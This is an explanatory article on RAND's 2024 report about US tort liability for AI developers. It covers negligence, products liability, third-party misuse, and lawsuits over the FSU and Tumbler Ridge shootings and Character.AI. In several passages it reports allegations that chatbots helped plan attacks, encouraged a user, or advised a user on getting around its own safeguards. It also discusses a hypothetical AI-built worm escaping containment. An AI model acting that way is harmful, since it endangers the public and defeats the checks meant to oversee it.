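# RAND's 2024 Report on US Tort Liability for Large-Scale AI Damages and Misuse

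## The report and the tort law it explains

In 2024 RAND, an American nonprofit research organisation, published *U.S. Tort Liability for Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence Damages*, a 65-page report on AI and tort law. A tort is a civil wrong for which the injured person can sue for money or a court order. The report covers what AI developers would owe if a model caused large-scale harm, or if someone else used a model to cause it. These developers are the companies that train AI models and store, use or release them. The main conclusion is that developers face considerable liability under existing law, particularly if they neglect safety, and that they can reduce it by being careful.

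Ketan Ramakrishnan, Gregory Smith and Conor Downey wrote the report. Ramakrishnan is an associate professor at Yale Law School. He is also associate reporter for the American Law Institute's project on civil liability for AI, according to *Ketan Ramakrishnan*, his profile at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center. The institute's members are judges, lawyers and scholars, and American courts often follow its summaries of the law. Smith is a policy analyst at RAND and has a law degree from Columbia, according to his Lawfare page, *Gregory Smith*.

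The report came out of RAND's Technology and Security Policy Center. Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Technology and Security Policy Center* records a $6 million gift in August 2024 from Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker whose causes include risks from advanced AI. RAND's president, Jason Matheny, allocated the money to the centre. The gift is evidence of support for the centre in general, but does not establish who paid for this study.

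The report was in circulation by 9 October 2024, when a law blog reproduced its abstract and findings in a post called *AI Liability* (2024). It is a legal analysis that describes the basic features of U.S. tort law and what they mean for AI developers. RAND says the report is intended for developers, policymakers and other people without legal training.

The report begins with an introduction, which includes a short technical review, followed by a chapter on the nature of tort law. The longest chapter, at about twelve pages, covers negligence, the failure to take reasonable care. The chapter on products liability, the rules under which sellers are liable for injuries from defective products, is about nine pages. The later chapters are brief. One covers strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities, where the injured person does not have to prove carelessness, and another covers public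 nuisance, an unreasonable interference with a right that the public shares. The last chapter before the conclusion covers two possible defences under federal law: the First Amendment's protection of speech, and Section 230, a 1996 statute that shields online platforms from liability for content their users post.

The California bill SB 1047 would have required developers to adopt safety protocols that embodied a duty to take reasonable care against "critical harm". Lawfare reported that technology leaders opposed the bill. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024.

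### Judge-made law and its remedies

Judges make most tort law as they decide cases. A court settles a dispute and gives its reasons, and later courts in the same state follow or adapt them. Legislatures can change these rules by statute, but until they do, the rules apply to everyone, including companies whose technology no court has considered.

Each of the 50 states has its own body of tort law, and federal tort law exists alongside them. A court must therefore first decide which law applies to a case. The choice-of-law rules it uses are complex, and the result depends heavily on where the harm happened. If a California developer's model ran on servers in Virginia and disabled a hospital in Ohio, Ohio law might govern the hospital's suit even though the developer made every relevant decision in California. If hospitals in thirty states suffered the same outage, the developer might have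 to defend the same decisions under many sets of rules.

A plaintiff (the person suing) who wins can ask for compensatory damages, which *A Legal Risk Taxonomy for Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2024) defines as damages meant to put the plaintiff back where he or she stood before the wrong. Courts can add punitive damages to punish and deter especially bad conduct, though some jurisdictions don't allow them and the rest limit them. *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, an essay that favours stronger liability, describes the need to prove negligence and the scarcity of punitive damages as the two main gaps in current law. A court can also issue an injunction, an order to do something or to stop doing it.

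### The elements of negligence

To win a negligence case, the plaintiff must prove a duty of care, a breach of that duty, factual cause, proximate cause and an injury. These could all be present if, for example, a haulage company skipped its brake inspections and one of its lorries failed to stop and hit a cyclist.

The company owed the cyclist a duty of care, the legal obligation to take reasonable care not to injure other people or damage their property. The company owes this duty to anyone its activities foreseeably put at risk, even without a contract. Skipping the inspections was a breach if a reasonably careful haulier would have carried them out, and a jury usually decides whether one would have.

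Factual cause means that the injury would not have happened without the careless conduct. If a company carelessly fails to inspect a vehicle's brakes, but the vehicle crashes because of a hidden brake fault that no inspection could have revealed, the company's carelessness did not cause the crash.

Proximate cause limits how far responsibility extends. Suppose the crash closes the road, and a motorist on the detour is hurt when a tree falls on the car. The motorist would not have been there if the haulier had done its inspections, but a court would very likely find the injury too remote or too unforeseeable to hold the haulier responsible. Finally, negligence liability requires an injury, so a company that skips inspections for years without hurting anyone is not liable in negligence.

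Each element is harder to apply when the careless party is an AI developer. The general duty mainly protects people's bodies and property, and covers financial and emotional injuries in more limited ways. In a separate 2026 article, *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan proposes that courts extend the duty to these injuries when a model behaves much as a human wrongdoer would.

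Factual cause can also be difficult to prove in practice. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024), another separate work, gives the example of a thief who uses an AI system to steal someone's bank login. The victim may never learn that AI was involved, let alone which system. A victim who does find out may still face a developer, a company that modified the model, an internet intermediary and a user, each blaming the others. Proximate cause matters most in cases of third-party misuse, when someone other than the developer uses the model to injure people.

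### Why industry custom counts

"Reasonable care" is a broad standard, so jurors need something to measure a company against, and industry practice is an obvious candidate. Ramakrishnan, Smith and Downey write that if most or many companies take a certain precaution, courts will typically treat a failure to take it as strong evidence of negligence.

A company that skips a common precaution will struggle to argue that nobody knew about the danger, or that the precaution was impractical or cost too much, because its competitors knew about the danger and were able to take the precaution and pay for it. Custom also helps courts with questions that jurors cannot easily answer themselves, such as how much testing a new model needs. Van der Merwe and colleagues point to industry standards and expert testimony as the usual remedy for a court's lack of technical knowledge. They caution that many of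 the field's leading researchers have close professional and social ties to the companies whose conduct they would be assessing.

Industry custom does not settle whether a developer took reasonable care. A developer that skips a common practice can argue that it did something equally rigorous instead, but it can still lose if it follows common practice, because a whole industry may be careless. The classic American example is *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), in which a federal appeals court held tugboat owners responsible for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive the weather forecast, even though few tug owners supplied them at the time.

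The legal standard for AI can therefore rise without new legislation. Once the leading developers adopt a safety practice and others copy it, a developer that has not adopted it becomes easier to sue.

### What developers stand to lose

The report's first finding is that the duty of reasonable care applies to AI developers by default, even if no one enacts a liability rule for AI. The duty covers all of a developer's work, including how it builds, tests, stores and releases a model. A company could therefore be liable for a model it never meant the public to have.

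The report then lists precautions that a developer would be unwise to skip. They include red-teaming (deliberately trying to make a model behave dangerously), evaluations for dangerous capabilities, further training to limit unsafe behaviour, safeguards against misuse, and monitoring of models that customers reach through the developer's servers. Developers should also protect model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because anyone who steals them can run the model without the developer's oversight. The manner of release also matters because some ways of releasing a model make it easier for others to remove its safeguards.

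Developers have an incentive to take this kind of care because it makes harm less likely and, if harm happens anyway, makes a finding of negligence less likely. But Van der Merwe and colleagues warn that a company might avoid investigating or documenting its model's risks for fear that the records would later help a plaintiff show what the company knew. They suggest that legislatures could require the documentation or make it count in the developer's favour.

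It is hard to say how much a given lapse would cost a developer. Courts had decided few if any cases about general-purpose AI models when the report appeared, so its conclusions are forecasts from older law. Ramakrishnan, Smith and Downey say there is substantial uncertainty about how courts will apply that law. Courts in different states may disagree. Lay juries apply loose standards to the facts of each case, and their verdicts are difficult to predict, especially when the technology is new. After a disaster with victims in many states, a developer could face a long series of expensive suits under different rules, and large enough damages could bankrupt it.

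These conditions create strong pressure to settle. A developer (or its insurer) facing a plausible claim may prefer to pay a large but known sum rather than risk a jury verdict. Most viable tort claims end in settlement, according to van der Merwe and colleagues. A settled case produces no ruling, so later developers and plaintiffs learn little about the law from it. Cases that go to judgment can take years or even decades, though the prospect of long litigation may itself make a company more cautious.

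### The authors' advice

The report advises developers to adopt the state-of-the-art precautions listed above. It advises industry bodies, and developers that already take safety seriously, to invent better safety procedures, use them, publicise them and issue them as formal standards. Because of the role of custom in tort law, a court can hold other companies to a published standard that is widely followed, so a developer that improves its own practice can also raise the legal risk for a careless competitor.

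Ramakrishnan, Smith and Downey are more tentative in their advice to legislators, saying that policymakers "may wish" to clarify or change the liability rules, add regulation, or both. They worry that uncertainty makes some companies too cautious while others ignore the risk. A statute could specify when a developer or someone else is liable and set minimum safety requirements for the kinds of AI development most dangerous to national security or public welfare. Congress was still debating the matter in autumn 2026, when several senators from both parties pressed for civil and criminal liability for the misuse of advanced models, as Law360 reported in *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*.

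The report also gives reasons why clearer liability rules might not be enough. One is that the threat of a lawsuit only influences a company that believes the danger is real, and some developers may dismiss serious risks because of idiosyncratic views. Van der Merwe and colleagues add that the companies most eager to release models may be the ones that have most underestimated the danger.

### The limit set by a company's assets

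The other reason is that a company cannot lose more than it has. To take an invented example, suppose a model has a 1% chance of causing $100 billion in harm. The expected loss to society is $1 billion, so a precaution that costs $300 million and removes the risk entirely is clearly worth buying.

Now suppose that the developer is worth $10 billion. If the disaster happens, the victims can recover at most that amount, so the developer's expected loss is at most 1% of $10 billion, or $100 million. A developer that considers only money would not spend $300 million to avoid that loss, so it would leave the risk in place. The same is true for any precaution against this risk that costs between $100 million and $1 billion. The $100 million figure assumes that a court would certainly hold the developer fully liable. If the chance of that were 50%, the expected loss would fall to $50 million.

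Real companies do not reason quite like this, since executives also care about their reputations and the people they might hurt. But tort law supplies the financial incentive, and that incentive is too weak for the largest harms.

Compulsory insurance could close part of the gap. If the law required the developer in the example to carry $100 billion of cover, a premium that matched the risk would be about $1 billion a year, treating the 1% as an annual chance. The $300 million precaution would then pay for itself, provided that the insurer lowered the premium in return. Van der Merwe and colleagues raise the idea of requiring cover for damages beyond what a company could pay itself, but note that insurers usually insist on a cap and may find catastrophic AI risks impossible to price. A regulation requiring the precaution would work regardless of the developer's wealth.

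## When a developer is liable for a criminal's misuse: a computer worm and two shootings

A developer's liability is hardest to predict when someone else used the model to do the damage. RAND covers this in the negligence chapter, under the heading "Intervening Agency and Liability for Third-Party Misuse". An intervening agent is a person who acts after the defendant's carelessness and before the injury. If a plumber leaves the keys in an unlocked van, and a thief steals it and hits a pedestrian, the thief is the intervening agent. The plumber will argue that the theft was a superseding cause, a later act that relieves the earlier careless party of liability.

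*AI Liability* reproduces findings that most American courts hold a defendant liable for negligently enabling someone else to cause harm, whether maliciously or by mistake, if the defendant could reasonably have foreseen it. In practice, some courts require the misconduct to have been readily or especially foreseeable, and courts may refuse to impose liability even for foreseeable misuse.

The same developer could therefore win in one state and lose in another. If it knows that a small fraction of its users try to write malicious software, that knowledge may well make an attack foreseeable under the majority approach. A stricter court might require some sign that a user was close to succeeding. In a state that refuses such claims altogether, a judge would dismiss the suit before trial.

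### What makes misuse foreseeable

Ramakrishnan, Smith and Downey see arguments on both sides of whether a developer could have foreseen misuse. People in the field openly debate the risks, and several leading developers take significant precautions against them, so a developer would struggle to claim that nobody had thought of the danger. But many of these risks are new and had not materialised when the report appeared, so a court might decide that a developer could not have foreseen an unprecedented attack.

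For a well-publicised danger such as AI-assisted hacking, the first argument seems stronger. A developer cannot avoid it by leaving out safeguards, because its competitors' safeguards also count as evidence. The novelty argument also weakens with time, since it helps a defendant much more after the first serious attack of a given kind than after the second.

But van der Merwe and colleagues point out that courts sometimes call an injury unforeseeable because they think it would be unfair or undesirable to make the defendant pay. In a single case, foreseeability can come up when a judge decides whether there was a duty of care, when a jury considers breach, and again under proximate cause. Abungu (2026), writing in the *Journal of Tort Law*, proposes that courts replace detailed factual inquiries about duty with clear general rules that favour plaintiffs. Courts would still examine the facts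 closely when considering breach and proximate cause, to keep liability from extending too far.

Under section 19 of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an American Law Institute summary of tort law, conduct can be careless because it foreseeably combines with or permits someone else's improper conduct. Under section 34, when another person's independent act is also a factual cause of the harm, the defendant is liable only for harm that results from the risks that made its own conduct careless.

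The plumber was careless to leave the keys in the van because a thief might take it and drive dangerously. The pedestrian's injury results from that risk, so the theft does not relieve the plumber of liability. If the thief instead found a hammer in the van and attacked a neighbour with it a week later, the plumber would probably not be liable, because the risk of a hammer attack is not what made leaving the keys careless.

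### The worm, element by element

Van der Merwe and colleagues give an example that fits these rules closely. A company releases a powerful general-purpose AI system without carefully evaluating its potential for misuse or giving it reasonably effective safeguards. Within months, a criminal uses the system to develop a sophisticated computer worm, a program that spreads by copying itself from machine to machine. The worm causes millions of dollars in property damage. The criminal could not have developed or used the worm without access to the system, and reasonable safeguards would have prevented both. Van der Merwe and colleagues conclude that the developer is plausibly liable under existing law.

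The plaintiffs would first need to show that the developer owed them a duty of care. The general duty should apply, because the developer chose to release a system that put other people's property at risk. A judge could still decide that the duty does not extend to crimes by users. Very large losses might make that more likely, because judges sometimes limit a company's liability when they consider "enormous" or "indeterminate" liability unfair.

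One common way to decide whether a developer breached its duty of care is to compare the cost of a precaution with the harm it would prevent on average. Judge Learned Hand set out this approach in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). Suppose, using invented figures, that the release carries a 3% chance of a worm that does $400 million in damage, and that a $2 million safeguard would cut the chance to 1%. The safeguard would reduce the expected damage from $12 million to $4 million, saving other people $8 million on average. A jury that accepted those figures would have good reason to find a breach.

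The developer's lawyers would dispute the figures. The safeguard costs $2 million, which is 0.5% of the $400 million in damage, so it is worth its cost only if it lowers the chance of a worm by at least half a percentage point. An expert for the defence might testify that determined criminals would get around the safeguard and that the chance would fall only from 3% to 2.7%, which would save $1.2 million in expected damage.

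The safeguard's cost might also include more than engineering work. Security professionals write attack code to test their clients' defences, and a system that refused their requests would be less useful to them. If that loss of usefulness came to $7 million, the safeguard would cost $9 million in total, and leaving it out would be reasonable on these figures.

Jurors rarely get estimates this precise, which is one reason industry custom matters so much. A developer that skipped its evaluations would have trouble defending a low estimate of the risk. If it also broke a statute designed to prevent this kind of harm, courts would often treat the violation as strong or even conclusive evidence of negligence.

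Factual cause is easy to establish in the example only because the article assumes the criminal needed the unguarded system. In a real case, the victims would have to prove that need. A skilled programmer who used the model to save a few hours could have built the worm without it. The developer might also argue that the criminal would have switched to a competitor's model. The victims' case would be strongest if the criminal were a novice whose chat logs showed repeated failures until the model helped.

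A careless developer can still win on factual cause. In the invented example, the safeguard cuts the chance of a worm from 3% to 1%, so it would prevent two out of three such worms. It would therefore more likely than not have prevented this one, which meets the usual standard of proof. If the safeguard cut the chance only to 2%, it would still prevent $4 million in expected harm at a cost of $2 million, so omitting it would still be careless. But it would prevent only one worm in three, so the victims would probably lose unless they had other evidence about this particular criminal.

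The developer's remaining argument is that the crime was a superseding cause. Van der Merwe and colleagues describe the modern trend as treating misuse as a superseding cause only if the defendant could not have foreseen it. Section 34 leads to a similar result here. The release was careless because a criminal might use the system for a cyberattack, and a criminal did. The developer would have a stronger argument if its only lapse had been failing to guard against malicious software and a user had instead used the model for a romance scam.

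The developer could not make this argument in another of the article's examples, in which its own researchers prompt a model to create a worm during testing. The worm escapes through a weakness in the developer's containment measures and spreads to millions of machines. No outside criminal is involved, so the case would centre on whether the developer took reasonable care in its testing.

In either example, the type of injury affects who can recover. The owner of a ruined machine has suffered property damage. A shop that lost a week's sales because the worm disabled its supplier has suffered only a financial loss, and negligence law protects people less fully against that kind of loss.

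### The comparison with guns

Ramakrishnan, Smith and Downey would not be surprised if states disagreed about liability for enabling the misuse of AI, since they already do for guns. In *Hamilton v. Beretta* (2001), New York's highest court held that handgun makers owed people shot with illegally obtained guns no duty of care in marketing and distributing their products. The judges said that foreseeability alone does not create a duty. They were concerned about the very large number of possible plaintiffs and the long chain of people between a manufacturer and a shooting.

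The Ohio Supreme Court took a different view in *Cincinnati v. Beretta* (2002), which allowed the city to pursue a negligence claim against gun makers. The majority reasoned that the claim was about the companies' own conduct in making, marketing and distributing guns, so their lack of control over criminals did not defeat it.

An AI developer could cite the New York decision, and victims of misuse could cite the Ohio one. More recent gun cases are a less useful guide because the Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act, which Congress passed in 2005, bars most suits against gun makers and sellers over crimes committed with their products. Its exceptions include suits against sellers who supply a gun to someone they know, or should know, is likely to misuse it, and suits against companies that knowingly break laws on the sale or marketing of guns.

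Families of children and staff killed at Sandy Hook Elementary School relied on the marketing exception. Connecticut's Supreme Court let part of their suit proceed in 2019, and they settled for $73 million in 2022. In 2025, the U.S. Supreme Court applied the 2005 statute and unanimously rejected Mexico's suit against American gun makers. AI developers cannot invoke this statute, so a gun maker's victory under it is weak evidence of how a state court would treat them. Any similar protection for developers would require new legislation.

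Guns also differ from some AI models in how much control the maker keeps. A gun maker loses control of a gun when it sells it, much as a developer loses control of a model when it publishes the weights. But a developer that runs the model on its own servers can watch for dangerous use and close accounts. A court may expect more of a company with this power, such as OpenAI, which runs ChatGPT, the chatbot at issue in the two sets of shooting suits.

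### The Florida State University suits

The shooting suits involve two theories of negligence. One is that ChatGPT helped the attacker, which would make OpenAI's product part of the cause. The other is that OpenAI knew an attacker was dangerous and failed to warn anyone. The second theory faces an extra obstacle because American law generally imposes no duty to protect people from someone else's crime. The main exceptions depend on a special relationship, such as that between a mental-health professional and a patient.

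A gunman killed two people at Florida State University in April 2025. In August 2026 a survivor filed a federal suit against OpenAI and more than a dozen affiliated companies (Sutton, 2026, *FSU shooting survivor sues OpenAI, claims ChatGPT helped plan fatal campus attack*). The widow of a man killed in the attack also alleges that ChatGPT helped the gunman plan it. She has disputed OpenAI's free-speech defence (Law360, *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*).

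OpenAI has asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss a woman's claim that ChatGPT encouraged the shooting. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* gives two of the company's arguments: that it could not have known what the gunman planned, and that it had no duty to warn in a way that could have prevented the attack.

The strength of the first argument depends on how specifically a developer must foresee a crime. OpenAI may not have foreseen that this user would attack this university, but it could have foreseen that some user would seek help with a shooting. Most courts do not require a defendant to predict the exact victim or date. A court that required misuse to be especially foreseeable might look for warning signs in the gunman's own conversations.

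The argument about warnings does not address the allegation that ChatGPT's replies contributed to the attack. There, the plaintiffs' greater difficulty may be proving factual cause. People carry out shootings without help from AI, so the plaintiffs would need evidence that the replies made a difference, for instance by encouraging a man who would otherwise have given up. The legal and general press had reported no ruling on these questions by early December 2026.

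### Tumbler Ridge and the duty to warn

On 10 February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia, and then killed herself. She shot her mother and younger brother at home, then five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school. OpenAI's safety system had flagged her ChatGPT account for conversations involving gun violence, and the company closed it in June 2025 without telling the police. She later opened a second account.

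By November 2026, OpenAI faced 41 suits over the shooting from victims' families, survivors, the provincial government and the local school district. *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits* (McIntyre, 2026) reported the plaintiffs' claim that two employees who reviewed the account saw a credible threat of serious physical harm and recommended contacting the Canadian authorities. British Columbia alleges that the company's leadership rejected an internal recommendation to notify the police, according to Law360's *British Columbia Joins In Blaming OpenAI In School Shooting*. OpenAI has said it concluded that the threat did not meet its threshold for reporting.

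These allegations give the plaintiffs a much stronger argument for foreseeability than the plaintiffs in the Florida suits have. If they are true, OpenAI's staff had identified this user as dangerous months before she killed anyone. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later wrote to the town that he was "deeply sorry" the company had not alerted the police. But an apology does not establish a legal duty, and OpenAI argues that it had none to warn law enforcement of impending violence.

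Mark Stacey, whose wife died at the school, responds to that argument by comparing OpenAI to a psychotherapist. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), California's Supreme Court held that therapists must take reasonable care to protect people their patients threaten. In a court filing that McIntyre describes, Stacey argues that some people, including Van Rootselaar, used ChatGPT much like a therapist, and that OpenAI therefore owed a comparable duty. OpenAI replies that neither it nor ChatGPT is a licensed psychotherapist under California law.

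The comparison would extend *Tarasoff* a long way. A therapist has professional training and usually knows the patient, while OpenAI has a huge number of users whom its staff never meet. The patient in *Tarasoff* had also threatened a particular woman, so it could matter whether Van Rootselaar's messages pointed to identifiable victims. On the other hand, OpenAI's staff allegedly reviewed the conversation, and a court could recognise a narrow duty that begins only when employees have examined an account and found a credible threat.

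Even then, the families would have to prove that a warning would probably have prevented the shooting. About eight months passed between the closure of the first account and the attack. The court would need to consider what the police could lawfully have done in that time and whether it would have stopped her.

A claim that OpenAI's service helped or encouraged Van Rootselaar would not depend on a duty to warn. TechSpot's *British Columbia sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026) reported that the province has accused OpenAI of unsafe product design as well as negligence. *Mother Jones* has reported that ChatGPT advised her on how to get around its safeguards. If that is correct, it would be relevant to whether those safeguards were reasonable. Her second account raises a similar question about how well OpenAI enforced its ban.

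An American court may not decide any of this. According to Weichel (2026), in *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*, OpenAI argued in September 2026 that the suits belonged in British Columbia because the witnesses and records are there. The individual plaintiffs responded that nearly everyone involved in reviewing the account was based in California, and that British Columbia's wrongful-death rules could leave some families with very little compensation. If the suits moved to Canada, their outcome would be weak evidence of how American courts treat misuse.

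OpenAI lost a dispute over evidence on 3 December 2026, when Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley of the federal court in Northern California refused its request to keep all of Van Rootselaar's chat logs secret. The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) reported that she ordered their release on 8 December, except for some redactions and the conversations about weapons and explosives. She called ChatGPT's responses to a user who said she was a minor with mental-health problems "a central issue in these cases".

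The order does not decide whether OpenAI is liable, and journalists had reported no decision on OpenAI's motion to dismiss by 5 December. Corley also found that OpenAI had not shown that the Stored Communications Act, a federal law restricting the disclosure of users' electronic communications, applies to ChatGPT. If other judges agree, future plaintiffs may more easily obtain the conversations they need to prove what a model contributed to a crime.

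## Products liability and other claims: the worm and the Character.AI case

The worm's victims could also bring a products liability claim, which depends mainly on the condition of the product. Florida's Supreme Court extended strict liability for defective products to foreseeable bystanders in *West v. Caterpillar Tractor* (1976), as other states had already done. A hospital whose computers the worm ruined could therefore sue the developer even if it had never bought or used the model.

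Products liability applies only if the developer sold the product or otherwise distributed it commercially. If the worm escapes from the developer's own tests, the victims would therefore have to rely on negligence.

RAND's chapter on products liability first discusses whether AI systems are products, then covers defective design and defective warnings. The law firm Anderson Kill lists manufacturing defects as another category. A product has a manufacturing defect when it departs from its maker's design, as a bicycle with a badly welded frame does. This category is unlikely to help the worm's victims, since every copy of a model normally has the same weights.

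### Whether an AI system is a product

The American Law Institute's 1998 *Restatement* on products liability defines a product as tangible property distributed commercially for use or consumption. Other things, such as electricity, count if their distribution and use are similar enough. Software is hard to classify under this definition, partly because courts generally refuse to treat ideas and words as products. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), a federal appeals court ruled for the publisher of a mushroom encyclopedia after two people relied on the book and became seriously ill. But the court suggested that software might be a product if it failed to do what it was designed to do.

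Courts have since disagreed about apps. Ramakrishnan notes that a Missouri appeals court treated Lyft's ride-hailing app as a product in 2025, while a California state judge decided in 2023 that social media platforms were not products. Law professor Catherine Sharkey argued in Lawfare in 2024 that courts should ask whether a technology exposes society to grave, widespread harm. Under that approach, the scale of harm AI can cause is a reason to treat it as a product.

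The worm's victims would say their complaint was about missing safeguards, which are part of the model's design. A developer that ran the model on its own servers and charged for access would probably reply that it provided a service. That reply would be weaker if the developer had sold copies of the model for customers to run themselves.

### Safeguards as an alternative design

Under the risk-utility test, a court weighs a design's dangers against its benefits, considering any safer designs available at the time. The 1998 *Restatement* requires the plaintiff to show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the foreseeable risk and that the product was not reasonably safe without it.

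A stronger safeguard could well qualify. The victims might propose the same model with extra training to refuse requests for self-spreading code, and a filter to block any that it still produced. Their case would be stronger if a competitor already sold a model with both. They probably could not propose a model unable to write any software, because a court would likely see that as a different product.

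The jury compares costs and benefits much as it does in a negligence case, but states differ on who must prove what. Ramakrishnan quotes a standard California jury instruction under which the plaintiff must first prove that the design was a substantial factor in the harm. The defendant must then prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. If the experts were equally convincing about whether the filter would have been worth the inconvenience to security professionals, the developer would lose on that issue in California, but the victims would lose in a state that follows the 1998 *Restatement*.

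Published weights complicate the test, because users can retrain a model to remove its safeguards. The only effective precaution may be for the developer to keep the weights on its own servers, and it could argue that this is a decision about distribution rather than design.

### Whether the criminal's misuse defeats the claim

Foreseeable misuse does not automatically defeat a products claim. For example, a chair maker should expect people to stand on its chairs. Courts have been less receptive to such claims when the misuse is a serious crime. After the 1993 bombing of the World Trade Center, the Port Authority, which owned it, sued several fertiliser makers, arguing that they should have made their products harder to turn into explosives. A federal appeals court rejected the claim in *Port Authority v. Arcadian* (1999), reasoning that the bombers had transformed the products and that the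 makers could not reasonably have foreseen the attack.

The worm's victims could distinguish that case because fertiliser is one ingredient of a bomb, whereas the model in the example supplied expertise that the criminal lacked. Developers' precautions against misuse would also make the attack look foreseeable, as in a negligence case.

The developer would have a better defence if the criminal had first retrained the model to remove its safeguards. In *Robinson v. Reed-Prentice* (1980), a factory had cut a hole in the safety gate of a moulding machine, and a worker injured his hand. New York's highest court rejected his design claim, despite evidence that the manufacturer knew customers made such changes. If sued in New York, the developer could compare the retrained model to the altered machine.

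### Consumer expectations and malfunctions

Some states instead consider a product's design defective if it is more dangerous than an ordinary consumer would expect. This test is less favourable to the worm's victims, because the model could write malicious software, as the criminal wanted, and ordinary customers may have had no complaint. In *Gaines-Tabb v. ICI Explosives* (1998), victims of the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing lost a products claim against a fertiliser maker partly because they had not alleged that the fertiliser was less safe than its ordinary buyers would expect.

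A court might instead consider what bystanders expect. A hospital manager could reasonably expect that a commercial chatbot would not build a worm for a stranger. But California, which allows both tests, uses this one only for products whose safety ordinary people can judge from everyday experience, and few jurors know how often a model's safeguards fail.

The malfunction doctrine helps plaintiffs who cannot identify a specific defect. If the steering on a new car locks on a straight road, a jury may infer that the car was defective without knowing which part failed. The accident must be of a kind that defects usually cause, and the plaintiff must rule out other likely causes.

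The ALI Adviser's *Recovering Strict Products Liability for the Age of AI* argues that the Restatement's approach, which treats a malfunction as a departure from what the manufacturer evidently intended, fits AI badly. An airbag is supposed to inflate in response to particular physical triggers, so it is fairly easy to tell whether it worked. A model has no comparable specification for every request it might receive.

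Whether the worm counts as a malfunction would probably depend on how the criminal obtained it. If the developer had promised that its model would refuse to write malicious software, and the model produced the worm in response to a plain request, a jury could reasonably infer a defect. The inference would be weaker if the criminal had spent weeks disguising the project as a series of harmless tasks.

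### Warnings

A product can also be defective because it lacks a reasonable warning about a foreseeable danger. The plaintiff must show that the missing warning caused the injury, and some courts make this easier by presuming that people would have followed an adequate warning.

The presumption would do little for the worm's victims. A warning that the model could produce malicious software would not have deterred a criminal who wanted to use it for that purpose, and the victims would never have seen a notice addressed to users. They would do better to identify someone who could have acted on a warning, such as a company that built an app on the model without knowing how easily users could get around its safeguards.

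A warning claim can succeed even when a design claim fails. In *Liriano v. Hobart* (1998), New York's highest court held that a manufacturer could be liable for failing to warn about the danger of removing a safety guard, even if the removal ruled out a design claim. The victims would still need to show that a warning would have changed someone's behavior.

### *Garcia v. Character Technologies*

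The first major test of these rules was a lawsuit over the death of Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida. He began using Character.AI, an app that lets people talk to chatbots playing fictional characters, celebrities and other roles, in April 2023. His mother, Megan Garcia, alleged that he became addicted within a few months and that his mental health declined. He died by suicide in February 2024. Garcia sued Character Technologies, its two founders and Google, which had supplied the company with computing services.

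In *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida let most of Garcia's claims proceed. Judge Anne Conway ruled that the app was a product for claims that arose from defects in the app rather than from the ideas or expressions within it. The alleged defects included a failure to check users' ages, the lack of a way to exclude indecent content, and chatbots designed with human mannerisms.

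Some of Garcia's allegations were about what the chatbots wrote, but Conway reasoned that the harmful conversations were possible only because of the alleged design defects. This reasoning makes it hard to separate design from content, because a plaintiff can trace almost any harmful output to a design choice. It would also help the worm's victims, who could attribute the malicious code to a missing filter.

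Conway also allowed a claim that Google was liable as a component maker. Garcia had alleged that the model behind the app was first built at Google and that the app could not have run without Google's computing services. If a company builds another developer's model into an app, that developer could face a similar claim.

The defendants had argued that the First Amendment barred the whole suit. Conway agreed that Character Technologies could assert its users' right to receive speech, but said she was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech. She also did not rule that it lacks protection. The defendants had compared the app to video games and social media but, in her view, had not explained why words assembled by a language model were expressive. FIRE, a free-speech organisation, calls her analysis cursory on its case page, *Garcia v. Character Technologies,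 Inc*, and AEI's *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025) also criticises it.

### What the ruling established

Conway was deciding a motion to dismiss, a request to end a case before the parties exchange evidence. At that stage a judge assumes the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and asks whether they could plausibly support a legal claim. The ruling therefore allowed Garcia's claims to go forward under Conway's reading of Florida law, without deciding whether the app was defective or caused Sewell's death.

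Other judges may find the reasoning persuasive, but a federal trial court's interpretation of state law does not bind them or Florida's own courts. FIRE notes that a defendant in federal court has no automatic right to immediately appeal a judge's refusal to dismiss a case. According to Ramakrishnan, Bloomberg Law reported in January 2026 that Character Technologies and Google had agreed to settle Garcia's suit and four related ones. The settlement meant that no jury would consider the alleged defects and no appeals court would review Conway's ruling.

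*Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, a critical blog post, predicted that the decision would encourage more suits but might give plaintiffs false hope. More suits followed, and Ramakrishnan lists eleven others about chatbots and similar systems, nine of them against OpenAI.

### Abnormally dangerous activities and public nuisance

The standard example of an abnormally dangerous activity is blasting with explosives. To qualify, an activity must create a highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care, and it must not be in common use. Tech Policy Press' *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* proposes putting advanced AI in this category.

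Courts rarely extend this liability to sellers, because the buyer usually carries out and controls the dangerous activity. In *Indiana Harbor Belt Railroad v. American Cyanamid* (1990), a federal appeals court refused to apply it to a manufacturer whose toxic chemical leaked from a railway car. The court reasoned that only activities, not substances, can be abnormally dangerous, and that ordinary care could have prevented the leak. The developer could make both arguments about the worm, since the criminal carried out the attack and a reasonable safeguard would have stopped it. The victims would have a better argument if the worm escaped during testing, because the developer itself would have been carrying out the dangerous activity. They would still have to show that careful containment could not have made the tests reasonably safe.

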